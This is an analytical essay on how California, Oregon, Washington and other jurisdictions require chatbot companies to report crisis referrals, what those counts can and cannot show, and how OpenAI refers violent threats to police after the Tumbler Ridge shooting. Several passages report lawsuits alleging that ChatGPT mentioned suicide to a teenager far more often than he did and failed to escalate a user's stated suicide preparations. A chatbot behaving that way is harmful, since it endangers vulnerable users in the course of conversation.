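The first duty, in section 22602, has applied since January 2026. Operators may let a chatbot engage with users only if they maintain a protocol for preventing it from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a hotline, text line or similar service if they express suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. Operators must publish details of the protocol on their websites. This duty does not cover psychosis, mania or threats against other people.

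Section 22603 requires an annual report to the Office of Suicide Prevention in the state's public health department. The report has three parts, and the law leaves something unspecified in each.

| Required content | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|
| Number of crisis referral notices issued in the preceding calendar year | Which users and which kinds of notice to count |
| Protocols to detect, remove and respond to users' suicidal ideation | How precisely to describe what triggers a notice |
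| Protocols to prohibit chatbot responses about suicidal ideation or actions | Whether this means every response on the subject or only harmful ones |

The report may include *only* this information, and no personal information about users. The ban on personal information is sensible, but "only" also seems to exclude harmless totals that would make the count easier to interpret, such as the number of people who received a notice or the number who used the chatbot. A company that wanted to publish those totals would have to do so elsewhere.

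The office must post data from the reports on its website. It isn't clear whether "data" includes the descriptions of protocols or only the number of notices, though companies must publish details of their suicide protocols anyway.

A report filed in the second half of 2027 will cover January to December 2026, so a notice shown on January 1, 2026 will take at least 18 months to enter the public record. That first year of counting is nearly over, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT's safeguards more than once during it. A single annual total can't separate notices shown before a change from those shown after it. The report may also pair the count with the wrong protocols, because the law doesn't specify that it must describe the ones in force during the year counted.

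#### Californians or everyone?

The count has no stated geographic limit. The definition of an operator mentions a user in the state, but the reporting clause requires operators to report the number of times they have "issued" a notice under section 22602. Read literally, that could include a notice shown to someone in Brazil. A company could reasonably argue that section 22602 only governs its conduct toward Californians, since courts generally presume that a state's laws don't apply outside the state. That seems to me the better reading, but the text doesn't settle the question.

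Whether a company counts referrals worldwide or only in California could greatly change its total. California has about 39 million residents, so even if all of them used ChatGPT weekly, they would make up about 3% of its 1.2 billion weekly users. If users everywhere were referred at the same rate, a worldwide count would be at least 30 times as large as a Californian one.

#### Banners or replies?

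The law also doesn't define a notice. A company could refer a user to a crisis service with a banner outside the conversation, or the chatbot could give a helpline number in its reply. Banners are easy to log, but counting referrals in replies means searching the chatbot's text. The Ash study found that a count of banners can leave out many referrals made in replies.

Operators must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation." The Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable, and the Future of Privacy Forum adds that the law doesn't define suicidal ideation either. The clause is also odd because the final law requires companies to report how often they issued a notice, not a measurement of suicidal ideation.

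The Office of Suicide Prevention could settle some of this with a standard form, but it does not appear to have issued a form or counting instructions by early December 2026, and the law doesn't require it to. The health department told legislators that its existing staff could handle the work, according to Bennett's September floor analysis, *SB 243* (2025). That is plausible if the work is collecting and posting a few numbers. Checking how dozens of companies arrived at them would take considerably more effort.

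### How the duty narrowed

The January 2025 version of SB 243 applied to chatbots used by minors and required annual reports with a count of suicidal ideation identified in minors' chats (Digital Policy Alert, *Bill establishing obligations for chatbots used by minors (SB 243) was introduced*, 2025). Amendments then extended the bill to users of all ages and added a second count.

| Version | What companies had to count | Who received the report | Outside audit |
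|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Times the company detected suicidal ideation by users; times the chatbot brought up suicidal ideation or actions | Department of Health Care Services | Regular audits by a third party |
| July 2025 | The same two counts | Office of Suicide Prevention | Regular audits by an independent third party, with a public summary |
| September 2025, enacted | Crisis referral notices issued | Office of Suicide Prevention | None |

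The second of the original counts was more unusual because it covered the chatbot's behavior. The Raine complaint alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide to Adam 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did. Some of those mentions were presumably attempts to help, so the drafters would have had to define "brought up" carefully. Still, a company would have had to explain a high count of such mentions, whereas it can present a high number of referrals as evidence of diligence.

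The number of detections would have depended on each company's software. But if companies had also reported referrals, comparing the two counts would have shown the gap between detecting a signal and responding to it. No version of the bill in the table required companies to report both.

#### Reasons on record

In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) noted that the bill didn't tell the Department of Health Care Services what to do with the reports, and suggested naming a different recipient. It also suggested specifying that auditors be independent. The July version of the bill included both changes.

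According to the same analysis, requiring companies to report statistics raises a free-speech question, because American law limits the government's power to compel speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the bill on free-speech grounds, though its quoted objections concerned other provisions. It argued that the requirement for a suicide protocol was too vague for companies to know what would satisfy the law. That vagueness also makes the reported counts hard to compare, since two companies can comply while using very different triggers for a referral.

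The industry group TechNet and its allies argued that annual reports and audits would add significant expense for general-purpose models without reducing the risk to users much. The Assembly privacy committee answered in July that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had systems to detect suicidal ideation, so they presumably tracked how often those systems flagged it. The committee defended the audits as a way to keep companies from "grading their own homework."

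The committee's answer on cost was reasonable, since storing a total costs little compared with running the detector. But it was a little optimistic, because a company can have a detector without keeping a reliable annual count. That October, OpenAI was still describing its own estimates as an initial analysis.

On September 4, amendments removed the audits, replaced both counts with the count of referrals and postponed the first report until July 2027. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support. In a letter quoted by Bennett, the group objected to the loss of the audits and called the delay "an unacceptably long wait for transparency." It also criticized the exemptions for video games and smart speakers, and the weaker protections for minors. The objections Bennett quotes don't include the change in what companies would count, which may have mattered just as much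 for anyone hoping to learn from the figures.

None of the legislative analyses explains that change. It may have been made because notices are easier to count than suicidal users, or because industry wanted a less revealing number. Some indirect evidence suggests that the amendments resolved industry's complaint. Bennett's July floor analysis, also titled *SB 243* (2025), quotes TechNet's objection to the reports and audits, while the September analysis quotes only its objections to the definition and to private lawsuits. But an analyst could also have cut the earlier objection because the audits had been removed.

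By the time the bill passed, it no longer matched some supporters' reasons for backing it. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025), dated September 11, quotes the California State Association of Psychiatrists, which considered the annual report particularly important. The psychiatrists expected a count of suicidal ideation detected among minors, which would help clinicians and policymakers understand how chatbots affect young people's mental health. The bill before legislators instead required a count of notices, with no breakdown by age. It passed the Assembly 59 to 1.

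Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, had written to every California legislator about the need for safeguards after learning of Adam Raine's death, according to his office. He publicly argued for the bill on the grounds that companies should be accountable for their products. A number that nobody checks seems unlikely to do much for accountability without other information.

### Enforcement

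SB 243 relies on private lawsuits for enforcement. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, attorney's fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. TechNet objected that this exposes companies to lawsuits over trivial glitches and asked that only the attorney general enforce the law.

The annual report would be hard to enforce through private lawsuits. A family could plausibly argue that the lack of a crisis referral injured a relative, but it would be much harder to show that someone was injured because a company told the state it had issued 100,000 notices when it had issued 150,000. The law sets no fine for a late or inaccurate report and doesn't put any agency in charge of checking it. It does leave other laws in place, so a prosecutor might be able to use one of those.

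The threat of damages also gives companies a reason to show more notices. A missing notice can lead to a lawsuit, while an unnecessary one costs almost nothing, so a cautious legal department would recommend a low threshold for showing notices. But a company's communications staff may dislike the headline "chatbot issued 50 million suicide warnings" and prefer to count as few notices as the law allows. Both incentives can affect the reported count, and neither depends much on how many users are in danger.

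Companies also have to scan conversations automatically to find the users who need a notice. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that this may lead them to retain chats and draw sensitive conclusions about people's mental health, which could conflict with their duties under privacy laws. Removing identifiers from the annual report prevents it from revealing users' identities to the state, but doesn't limit what the company keeps.

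#### What Adam's Law changes

On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps both the general suicide protocol and SB 243's annual report. It replaces SB 243's separate duties toward known minors with a longer set of rules for children.

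From July 2027, a company that allows children to use its companion chatbot must give them timely referrals to crisis services as part of a documented protocol. TechNet raised concerns about overlap with SB 243, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119*. The requirements do overlap, since a banner shown to a suicidal 15-year-old could satisfy both laws. That banner would be counted in the annual referral total without showing that the user was a child.

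Adam's Law also brings back independent audits, but only for child safety. Companies that already offer a chatbot must have their first audit by January 1, 2029, and another every two years. Auditors must describe the company's safeguards and how it tested whether they work, which could reveal far more about crisis referrals than the annual count. But the public will see only a high-level summary, which doesn't have to include error rates. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, probably including the makers of many smaller companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

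Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation of Adam's Law and $15,000 for an intentional one. Those penalties don't apply to the annual report under SB 243. Another bill that would have amended the same part of the code, SB 300, went to the legislature's inactive file in August (CalMatters, *SB 300*, 2026). The 2026 session therefore ended with the reporting section unchanged.

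### What Anthropic's banner would add to the count

Anthropic described its suicide safeguards in December 2025, shortly before the duty to publish a protocol took effect. A small AI model scans active conversations on Claude's website and app for moments when crisis resources might help. When it flags one, a banner offers the user a chat with a trained professional, a helpline to call, or resources for their country. The listings come from ThroughLine, a company that maintains a directory of crisis services in more than 170 countries. Anthropic also trains Claude to respond with care and suggest human support where appropriate.

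The classifier flags possible suicidal thoughts as well as fictional scenarios centered on suicide or self-harm. Including fiction is defensible because some people describe their own situation through a character, and a novelist can ignore a banner. But it means that a banner doesn't necessarily mean anyone thought the user was suicidal.

SB 243 requires a notice when the *user* expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. Suppose a novelist is working with Claude on a chapter in which a character dies by suicide, and a crisis banner appears. On a strict reading, the novelist has not expressed any of these, and Anthropic could leave the banner out of its report. To do that consistently, Anthropic would need to separate fiction from disguised disclosure in every flagged conversation, which it doesn't have to do to show the banner. Counting every banner would be simpler and more reproducible,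 but the total would include an unknown number shown to people writing fiction.

Suppose another user tells Claude they want to die, the classifier misses it, and Claude suggests a helpline in its reply. A count of banners would omit this referral, even though it is much closer to what legislators had in mind. To interpret Anthropic's total, a reader would need to know how the company handled both cases, how confident the classifier must be before a banner appears, and whether the banner can appear again in the same conversation.

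### One million notices and 100,000

Suppose two companies, A and B, each have 100,000 users at risk of suicide during the year, and each of those users mentions suicide on ten separate occasions. Each company then has a million occasions on which a notice would be appropriate.

Company B's software detects 50,000 of those occasions. It also shows 50,000 notices to people who are not at risk, so B reports 100,000 notices. Company A reports 1,000,000. The table gives four possible explanations for the difference, and in each one A differs from B in only one way.

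| Company and explanation | Notices to users at risk | Notices to other users | Total | Share of the million occasions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 5% |
| A has better detection | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 95% |
| A has a looser trigger that adds only false alarms | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 | 5% |
| A shows ten banners for each one B would show | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 5% |
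| A has 19 times as many users who are not at risk | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 | 5% |

A reaches people in danger much better than B in the first case, but no better in the other three. A regulator who judged A by its high total might reward it for showing the same banner ten times, or might conclude that its chatbot was dangerous and punish it for finding people B had missed.

The looser trigger and the larger user base produce identical figures, so even if both companies reported how many notices went to people at risk, a reader would still need the number of users to know whether A's software was at fault. In practice, a looser trigger would usually catch some additional real cases, and several of these explanations would apply at once.

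The company with the lower total could also be just as good at finding people at risk. Suppose both companies identify all 100,000 people at risk and make no false alarms, but A shows each person a notice on all ten occasions while B shows one only on the first. They would again report 1,000,000 and 100,000, though they found the same people. The evidence on what people do after a referral gives little reason to assume that the nine extra notices help.

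### What the count can show

The count is more useful for tracking one company over time. If a company keeps the same trigger, the same rule for repeating notices and the same method of counting, a change in the total must come from its users, how they use the chatbot, or how the chatbot responds to them. If the total rose from 100,000 to 130,000 while the user base and the number of messages stayed flat, that would be a good reason to look for a cause. A new feature might be attracting more people in distress, or a few hundred users might have seen far more banners.

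The part of the report about protocols could make year-to-year comparisons possible if each company used it to state that its trigger had not changed since the previous year, or to give the date on which it did. Companies won't file a second report to compare with the first until 2028. Each company also reports as a single operator, so a company with several chatbots could change its total by shifting users from one to another, without changing either product.

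If a company has published an estimate of how many users needed help, the total can also set an upper limit on the share who received it. OpenAI's October 2025 estimate implied that about 1.2 million users showed explicit suicidal signs in a week, or 62 million "user-weeks" in a year. If OpenAI reported 6 million notices worldwide, no more than about 10% of those user-weeks could have included one. The real share would be lower if some notices went to people who weren't suicidal or if some users received several in the same week. For the same reasons, a total of 100 million would not show that everyone who needed a notice had received one.

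This calculation depends on which users the total covers. If Californians are 2% of ChatGPT's users and show suicidal signs at the average rate, they account for about 1.2 million of the user-weeks. A report of 1 million notices could then cover up to about 80% of those user-weeks. If the same million covered the whole world, the maximum would be below 2%. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI counts helpline numbers in ChatGPT's replies as notices, and that its estimate of suicidal users was about right.

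A report of zero referrals might be the most informative result. If a companion app has a million weekly users and they resemble ChatGPT's, about 1,500 would show explicit suicidal signs in a given week. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, a full year without a single occasion for a referral would be hard to believe. A report of zero would therefore suggest that the app's detection or its notices did not work, and a family suing the company could use it as evidence.

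## Other laws and investigations that demand figures

SB 243's annual count of crisis referrals is one of several ways the public may get figures that companies didn't choose to publish. In 2026 California considered a bill that would have required a more revealing report, and Oregon and Washington passed laws that also require referral counts. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and Australia can also demand internal information, though they may keep much of it confidential.

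### California's AB 1988

Assembly member Gail Pellerin introduced the Preventing AI User Self Endangerment (PAUSE) Act in February 2026. The April version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), defines a "credible crisis expression" as a user's statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm themselves or others. Companies would have had to judge this from context, not keywords alone. SB 243 leaves out threats to other people.

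If a user had written one evening that they wanted to die, the bill would have required the chatbot to immediately show them how to reach 988 and warn them that a second such statement within 72 hours would pause the conversation. If the user had written something similar the next morning, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had read the statements in context. The moderator would then have applied the company's published policy, which could mean lifting the pause, suspending the account, or notifying a contact or the authorities.

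Under the original bill, the pause ended after 20 minutes. The April version replaced the timer with human review but set no deadline, so a pause could have lasted minutes or days depending on how many moderators a company employed. The 72-hour window was somewhat arbitrary, since a user who mentioned suicide every four days would never have reached a moderator.

The workload could have been large. If Californians are 2% of ChatGPT's users, about 24,000 of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week, based on OpenAI's October 2025 estimate. If half of those wrote two such messages within 72 hours, moderators would have 12,000 pauses to review. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 2,000 hours a week, which would require about 50 full-time moderators for one company in one state. This doesn't count false alarms or threats to others.

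#### A more detailed report

From January 2028, companies would have had to report each year to the Office of Suicide Prevention, which will also receive the SB 243 reports. Their reports would have had to cover all the crisis expressions they detected, the duration and conditions of each pause, and any action they took in response to a pause. The April amendments added the last item, which would have made the reports much more informative.

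Suppose a company detects crisis expressions from 1,000 users, and 200 of them write a second one within 72 hours. Moderators lift 150 of the 200 resulting pauses without further action and notify someone in the other 50 cases. A reader could learn from the report that moderators took no further action in three-quarters of the cases they read. That would be a rough guide to how often a person thought the software's alert needed no escalation, although a moderator might also lift the pause for someone who had been in real danger and had calmed down.

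The report would have included little about the remaining 800 users, because the bill didn't require anyone to review an isolated crisis expression. The report also wouldn't have covered people the software missed, or what happened to the 50 people after the company notified someone. Moderators would have had to record their reasons for each decision, but the bill didn't require the company to report those reasons. It also didn't require the office to publish what it received.

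#### Arguments for and against

Pellerin argued that every minute matters when someone signals that they may harm themselves or others, and that a pause would direct people toward trained help. Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, the bill's sponsor, cited research showing that timely human intervention can reduce the risk of suicide, often within minutes. The state's family physicians said companies could use existing technology, according to the California Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1988 (Pellerin)* (2026).

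The state board that licenses therapists also supported the bill. Its legislative manager reports in *Legislative Update* that the board recommended requiring training for the moderators (Helms, 2026). The bill required only that a moderator be a human employee or agent of the company, which seems a low standard for someone deciding whether to call the police.

The research behind the bill supports connecting people with a counselor better than it supports pausing a chatbot. A person who ignores the 988 number during a pause loses the conversation without getting any help. In the survey of chatbot users described earlier, participants at the highest risk had almost no preference for crisis resources over a continued conversation, which gives some reason for concern.

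Opponents mainly objected to the bill's breadth. The California Broadband & Video Association wanted the bill to define companion chatbots more narrowly, based on New York's law, so that it would not cover tools that only answer questions. CCIA (2026), a trade group for computer and communications companies, warned that the definition of a crisis expression could cover ordinary speech. It also objected that mandatory wording would stop companies from adapting to new clinical evidence, and that human review and reporting would endanger the privacy of people discussing sensitive subjects.

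The privacy objection is stronger for the review than for the report, which could not have contained identifying information. In the review, a stranger would have read some of the most personal things a user had written, possibly because of a false alarm. Pellerin partly agreed with the critics about the breadth of the definition. The health committee wrote that she had shared feedback that it "could be too expansive", and the committee suggested refining it so that low-risk remarks would not lead to pauses.

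#### How the bill died

The Assembly's privacy committee approved AB 1988 by 14 votes to 0 in April, and the bill reached the Senate in May. The Senate's privacy committee scheduled three hearings for June, but Pellerin had all three canceled. GovBuddy still listed the bill as pending on July 3, but Helms reported on July 23 that it had died in the Senate committee, so none of its reporting duties will take effect. Neither source explains why Pellerin had the hearings canceled.

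The committees' work on the bill also exposed two weaknesses in SB 243. The first concerns who has to report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988 (Pellerin)* (2026) interprets SB 243 as applying only to platforms that offer *multiple* companion chatbots, in which case an app with a single chatbot might not have to report to the state. AB 1988 would have covered anyone who made a companion chatbot available in California.

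The second weakness is that the Office of Suicide Prevention may not last. The California Assembly Committee on Health pointed out that the law authorizes the public health department to set up the office but doesn't require this, so the department could close it or merge it into another office.

### What Adam's Law keeps confidential

Adam's Law, which California passed in 2026, requires independent audits of child safety but no count of crises or referrals. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version would have required the attorney general to publish an annual report with audit findings, trends and data on compliance, and would have given qualified researchers access to anonymized, aggregated audit data. The final text includes neither provision.

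Under the law as GovBuddy reproduces it, the company sends the attorney general a summary of each audit. The attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause and must keep it confidential. This protects trade secrets, but if an auditor found a serious failure in crisis detection, the public might see only the company's high-level summary.

One rule in the law does concern outcomes. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot, it must preserve the records that indicate self-harm or a risk of it for at least three years. The law doesn't require anyone to count such cases, but the records could help a court or investigator find out whether the company missed a warning.

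### Oregon, Washington and other states

*Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) reports that Washington's governor signed a companion chatbot law in late March 2026 and that Oregon enacted one on March 31. Both laws require companies to publish the number of crisis referrals they make instead of sending it to a state office.

Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires companies to post a report on a public website by December 31 each year. The report must give the number of referrals in the preceding calendar year and describe the company's protocol. Originally, companies would have sent the reports to the state's health authority, but an amendment replaced that with public posting.

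Oregon is more precise than California about what a referral must contain. Companies must give users contact information and a link for 988, or for a youth helpline if the company identifies the user as under 25. Only suggesting that the user talk to a crisis counselor is not enough. Companies must also have a plan, based on clinical best practice, for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, but they don't have to report how often they use the plan.

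Oregon's law may cover fewer products, though. A product counts as an AI companion only if it retains information about the user, asks unprompted questions about emotional topics and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. A company could argue that a general-purpose assistant doesn't meet the second condition because it mostly waits for the user to write.

Washington's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires companies to disclose on their websites and in their apps how many "crisis referral notifications" they issued in the preceding calendar year. Its definition of a companion chatbot is broader than Oregon's, and the crisis protocol it requires must cover eating disorders as well as suicide and self-harm. Two companies with the same software and similar users could therefore report different totals because one applied Washington's definition of self-harm and the other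 applied Oregon's.

Washington's law may also produce figures before California's does. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and read literally, it requires companies to publish their counts for the preceding calendar year, 2026, immediately, six months before the first California reports. A company might object that Washington did not require it to issue any notifications in 2026. The law also sets no date for updating the number.

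Oregon's law also takes effect in 2027, but it counts only referrals made under the law. A report posted in December 2027 would cover 2026, when there were none, so the first useful Oregon figure may not appear until the end of 2028.

As in California, it is unclear whether companies must count referrals worldwide or only within the state, but readers may be able to tell by comparing the counts published for each state. Washington has about 8 million residents and Oregon a little over 4 million, roughly a fifth and a tenth of California's population. If a company's counts for the same year are in roughly those proportions, it is probably counting state by state. If it publishes the same number for all three states, it is almost certainly counting referrals worldwide.

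Neither law requires outcome data, error rates or an outside audit.

Colorado's law, signed on May 29, 2026, requires annual reports to the attorney general, whose office must post the data publicly. BillTrack50 (2026) describes these as reports on crisis protocols and safeguards and does not mention a referral count, so it is unclear whether Colorado will be a fourth state with a published total.

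New York's law took effect in November 2025, before any of the others. It requires companies to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, but not to report how often they do so.

Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers* lists seven more states with such laws: Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Rhode Island. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), written before Hawaii's governor signed the state's bill, found that every enacted law required a crisis protocol. In Connecticut and Rhode Island, the protocol must also cover harm to others. The common features MultiState lists do not include a published count of referrals. Most of these laws may therefore lead to more referrals without making the number public.

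### Regulators' demands

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they measure, test and monitor the harms their chatbots may cause to children and teenagers. The agency can use such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC did not mention a standard count of users in crisis in its announcement, but a full answer about monitoring could well include one.

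The companies respond to the FTC, which decides what to publish. Publication can take years. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024.

The FTC's 2026 subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic are part of an investigation into possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in October that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The documents could include figures that no company has published on flags, missed cases or escalations. But FTC investigations are normally confidential, so the public would probably see them only if the agency sued or settled.

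The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services above a certain size to publish reports on how they moderate content. The reports must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation tools, which are not required for any of the American referral counts. The standard form for the reports has a category for self-harm.

The form, however, counts decisions about content and accounts, such as removing a post that encourages self-harm. A company that showed a suicidal user a helpline without restricting anything would have no moderation decision to report. The error rate measures whether the software applied the company's rules or the law correctly, not whether the user was in danger. The Act was written mainly for services that host or search other people's content, so it does not fit private conversations with a chatbot well.

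Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices to four companion chatbot companies in October 2025, including the makers of Character.AI and Nomi. It required them to explain how they protect children from sexual content and from material that encourages suicide or self-harm. Its announcement did not mention asking for the number of crises. eSafety has published summaries of the answers to earlier notices on other subjects, so some of these companies' answers may become public. It did not send these notices to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

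### Figures from court cases

Lawsuits have produced some unusually detailed numbers, but mostly about single users. In the *Raine* case, the family cited the number of flagged messages, and OpenAI cited the number of times ChatGPT prompted the user to seek help. Each side chose the count that helped its argument, and neither count shows how ChatGPT responds to other suicidal users.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compiled 18 cases from lawsuits and news reports in which people alleged that a chatbot had contributed to harm. Eleven involved suicide or self-harm, and seven involved violence or threats toward others. According to one entry, the man suspected of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University exchanged more than 200 messages with ChatGPT before and during the attack. That count doesn't show how many of the messages the company's software flagged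 or should have flagged.

Such a list can't supply an error rate, because it includes only cases that ended badly enough to attract attention. But lawsuits can reveal missed cases, which a count of referrals leaves out. In another of the 18, a 26-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT that he had completed his preparations for suicide. According to the lawsuit over his death, nobody escalated the conversation to the authorities.

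### The duties compared

Of the entries below, only Adam's Law and the Digital Services Act require an independent audit, and neither requires a count of people in crisis. "Outcome data" means information about what happened to the person, not about what the company did.

| Duty | Unit counted | Outcome data | Independent check | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Crisis referral notices | None | None | State website, after first reports in July 2027 |
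| California, AB 1988 (died in 2026) | Crisis expressions, pauses and company actions | None | None | Not required |
| California, Adam's Law | No crisis count | None | Child safety audit every two years | High-level summary only |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Crisis referrals | None | None | Public website, yearly |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Crisis referral notifications | None | None | Company's website and apps |
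| Colorado, HB 26-1263 | Protocols and safeguards; no count mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | Attorney general posts the data |
| New York's companion law | No count | None | None | No figures required |
| FTC orders, 2025 | No standard crisis count announced | Not specified | FTC can examine the answers | FTC decides |
| FTC subpoenas, 2026 | Documents on safety incidents and safeguards | Possible | FTC investigation | Normally confidential |
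| EU Digital Services Act | Moderation decisions, including on self-harm content | None | Yearly audit of the largest services | Public reports |
| Australia, eSafety notices | Answers about safeguards; no crisis count announced | Not specified | eSafety can examine the answers | eSafety decides |

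## Referrals to police over threats to others

None of the state laws above requires a company to publish how often it reports users to the police. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September about people who may hurt somebody else.

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's April 2026 post describes what can happen after software flags a conversation and a reviewer reads it. If the reviewer sees signs of serious real-world harm, the case goes to a deeper investigation, in which staff use "structured criteria" to rate the overall risk. Only a small share of cases reach this stage, and OpenAI consults mental health and behavioral experts on the difficult ones. If it concludes that the risk to others is imminent and credible, it notifies the police.

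OpenAI did not list the criteria for a referral, but it explained that a user need not have stated the target, means and timing of an attack. Suppose a man writes every night about how much he hates his coworkers, asks how long the police take to reach his office, and adds that everyone will soon know his name. He has mentioned no weapon or date, so a rule requiring all three elements would prevent a referral. The flexible criteria allow one, but they also leave more room for error, because reviewers have to infer what he left out, and he may only be angry or writing a thriller.

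OpenAI's earlier account of the policy sounded more discretionary. In Gizmodo's summary, a reviewer who found an imminent threat to others *could* report the user. In April, OpenAI wrote that in such cases "we notify law enforcement."

OpenAI bans most of the users it punishes over violence without reporting them to the police. Users can appeal a ban, so the share of bans that OpenAI reverses could roughly measure how often it bans people wrongly. The April post describes no way to appeal a police referral and no step in which OpenAI tells the user about one. A person whom OpenAI wrongly reported may therefore have no way to correct the record or learn where the police got their information.

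### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account that appeared to break the company's rules. Human reviewers decided that the user had broken the rules but that the account showed no "credible and imminent planning," so OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to the police. On February 10, 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

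The shooter had also used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system meant to catch people who return after a ban for violence, but the company found this account only after the shooter's name became public. It then shared the account with the police. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, disclosed this in a February 26 letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, two days after Solomon and other ministers questioned the company.

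O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible "several months ago" and would report the first account if it discovered the account today. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer repeated questions about exactly when it made the change.

"Several months" before February 26 probably means that the new rules were in place before the shooting. If so, there was a period before the shooting when OpenAI would have referred a banned account to the police under those rules, had anyone reviewed it again.

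OpenAI has since promised to review old cases under the looser criteria. Publishing the result would show how many users met the new criteria for referral but not the old ones. Such comparisons of two rules on the same cases are rare in this field, and this one would help readers judge whether a later rise in referrals came from an increase in dangerous users or only from the new rule.

People disagree about whether the June 2025 decision was reasonable at the time. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* states that the shooter had repeatedly shared detailed plans of the crime with ChatGPT. That seems to conflict with O'Leary's account, but the letter does not describe the messages, so it can't settle the question. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reports that families of the victims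 sued OpenAI in 2026, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit in the deaths and injuries. The lawsuit may make the messages public.

This case would have counted as a success in a measurement of the classifier alone, because the software worked. It would also have counted as a success in a table of enforcement actions, because OpenAI found a violation and banned the account. The failure was in the decision about whether to contact the police, and nobody outside the company could have seen it until after eight people had died.

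David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said that the shooting could have been prevented. A report from OpenAI might have prevented it, since the police would have had more than seven months to act. But they would have needed grounds to act on messages that OpenAI's own reviewers did not consider a sign of imminent violence, and they might still have responded wrongly.

### Canada's debate about a duty to report

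Canadian privacy law allows, but does not require, a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. Eby called for a national standard with a minimum reporting threshold that every company would have to follow. He argued that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds," especially when they face no consequences for failing to meet them.

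Solomon was more cautious, telling reporters in February that he would let OpenAI report on its changes before he and other ministers turned to legislation, though he said several AI safety bills were being prepared, including an update of the privacy law. Opposition members of parliament and outside experts complained that the government had been slow to regulate, according to Global News.

Eby's argument is strong on accountability. OpenAI chose the old threshold, applied it, changed it, and declined to say when it changed it, all without answering to anyone. A public rule would at least let a court or regulator check whether the company had followed it.

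The main arguments against a legal duty are that companies would report too many people and that users would lose their privacy. Suppose a company's investigators look at 5,000 worrying accounts in a quarter, and 20 of the owners would go on to attack someone. The table uses invented numbers to show what might happen under three rules.

| Rule | Referrals | Dangerous users referred | Dangerous users missed | Harmless users referred | Precision |
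|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User must state target, means and timing | 60 | 12 | 8 | 48 | 20% |
| Flexible criteria | 200 | 18 | 2 | 182 | 9% |
| Legal duty, with fines for staying silent | 2,000 | 19 | 1 | 1,981 | about 1% |

In this example, a company that moves from the strict rule to the flexible one reports six more dangerous people and 134 more harmless ones. Many people would accept that trade-off. Under the legal duty, it reports one more dangerous person than under the flexible rule and another 1,799 harmless ones, because a company that can be fined only for failing to report will report whenever it is in doubt. A large number of weak reports could also make it harder for police to spot the few urgent ones.

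This objection applies more to a badly designed duty than to any duty. Eby asked for a minimum threshold, which a legislature could set high, and a law could also penalize careless reports. Canadian police are also far from being flooded under the present rules. If Canadians are 2% of ChatGPT's users and referrals are spread evenly, OpenAI would refer about four Canadian cases a quarter at its current rate.

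The privacy objection is harder to answer with a better reporting threshold because it concerns people the company never reports. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI must protect the privacy of the vast majority of people who use its tools responsibly. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts should ideally talk to somebody, but they may keep quiet if they believe a chatbot might call the police.

Requiring companies to report the threats they know about also gives them a reason not to look for threats. OpenAI could report the Tumbler Ridge account only because it scanned conversations for violence and had people read the results. A competitor that did neither would have nothing to report and would still comply. A law would therefore have to cover detection too, and requiring companies to scan private conversations is a much bigger step than requiring them to report what they find.

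Enforcement could also be difficult. OpenAI had no office in Canada in February, and the country's privacy commissioner has said that foreign technology companies are hard to investigate when they have no office there.

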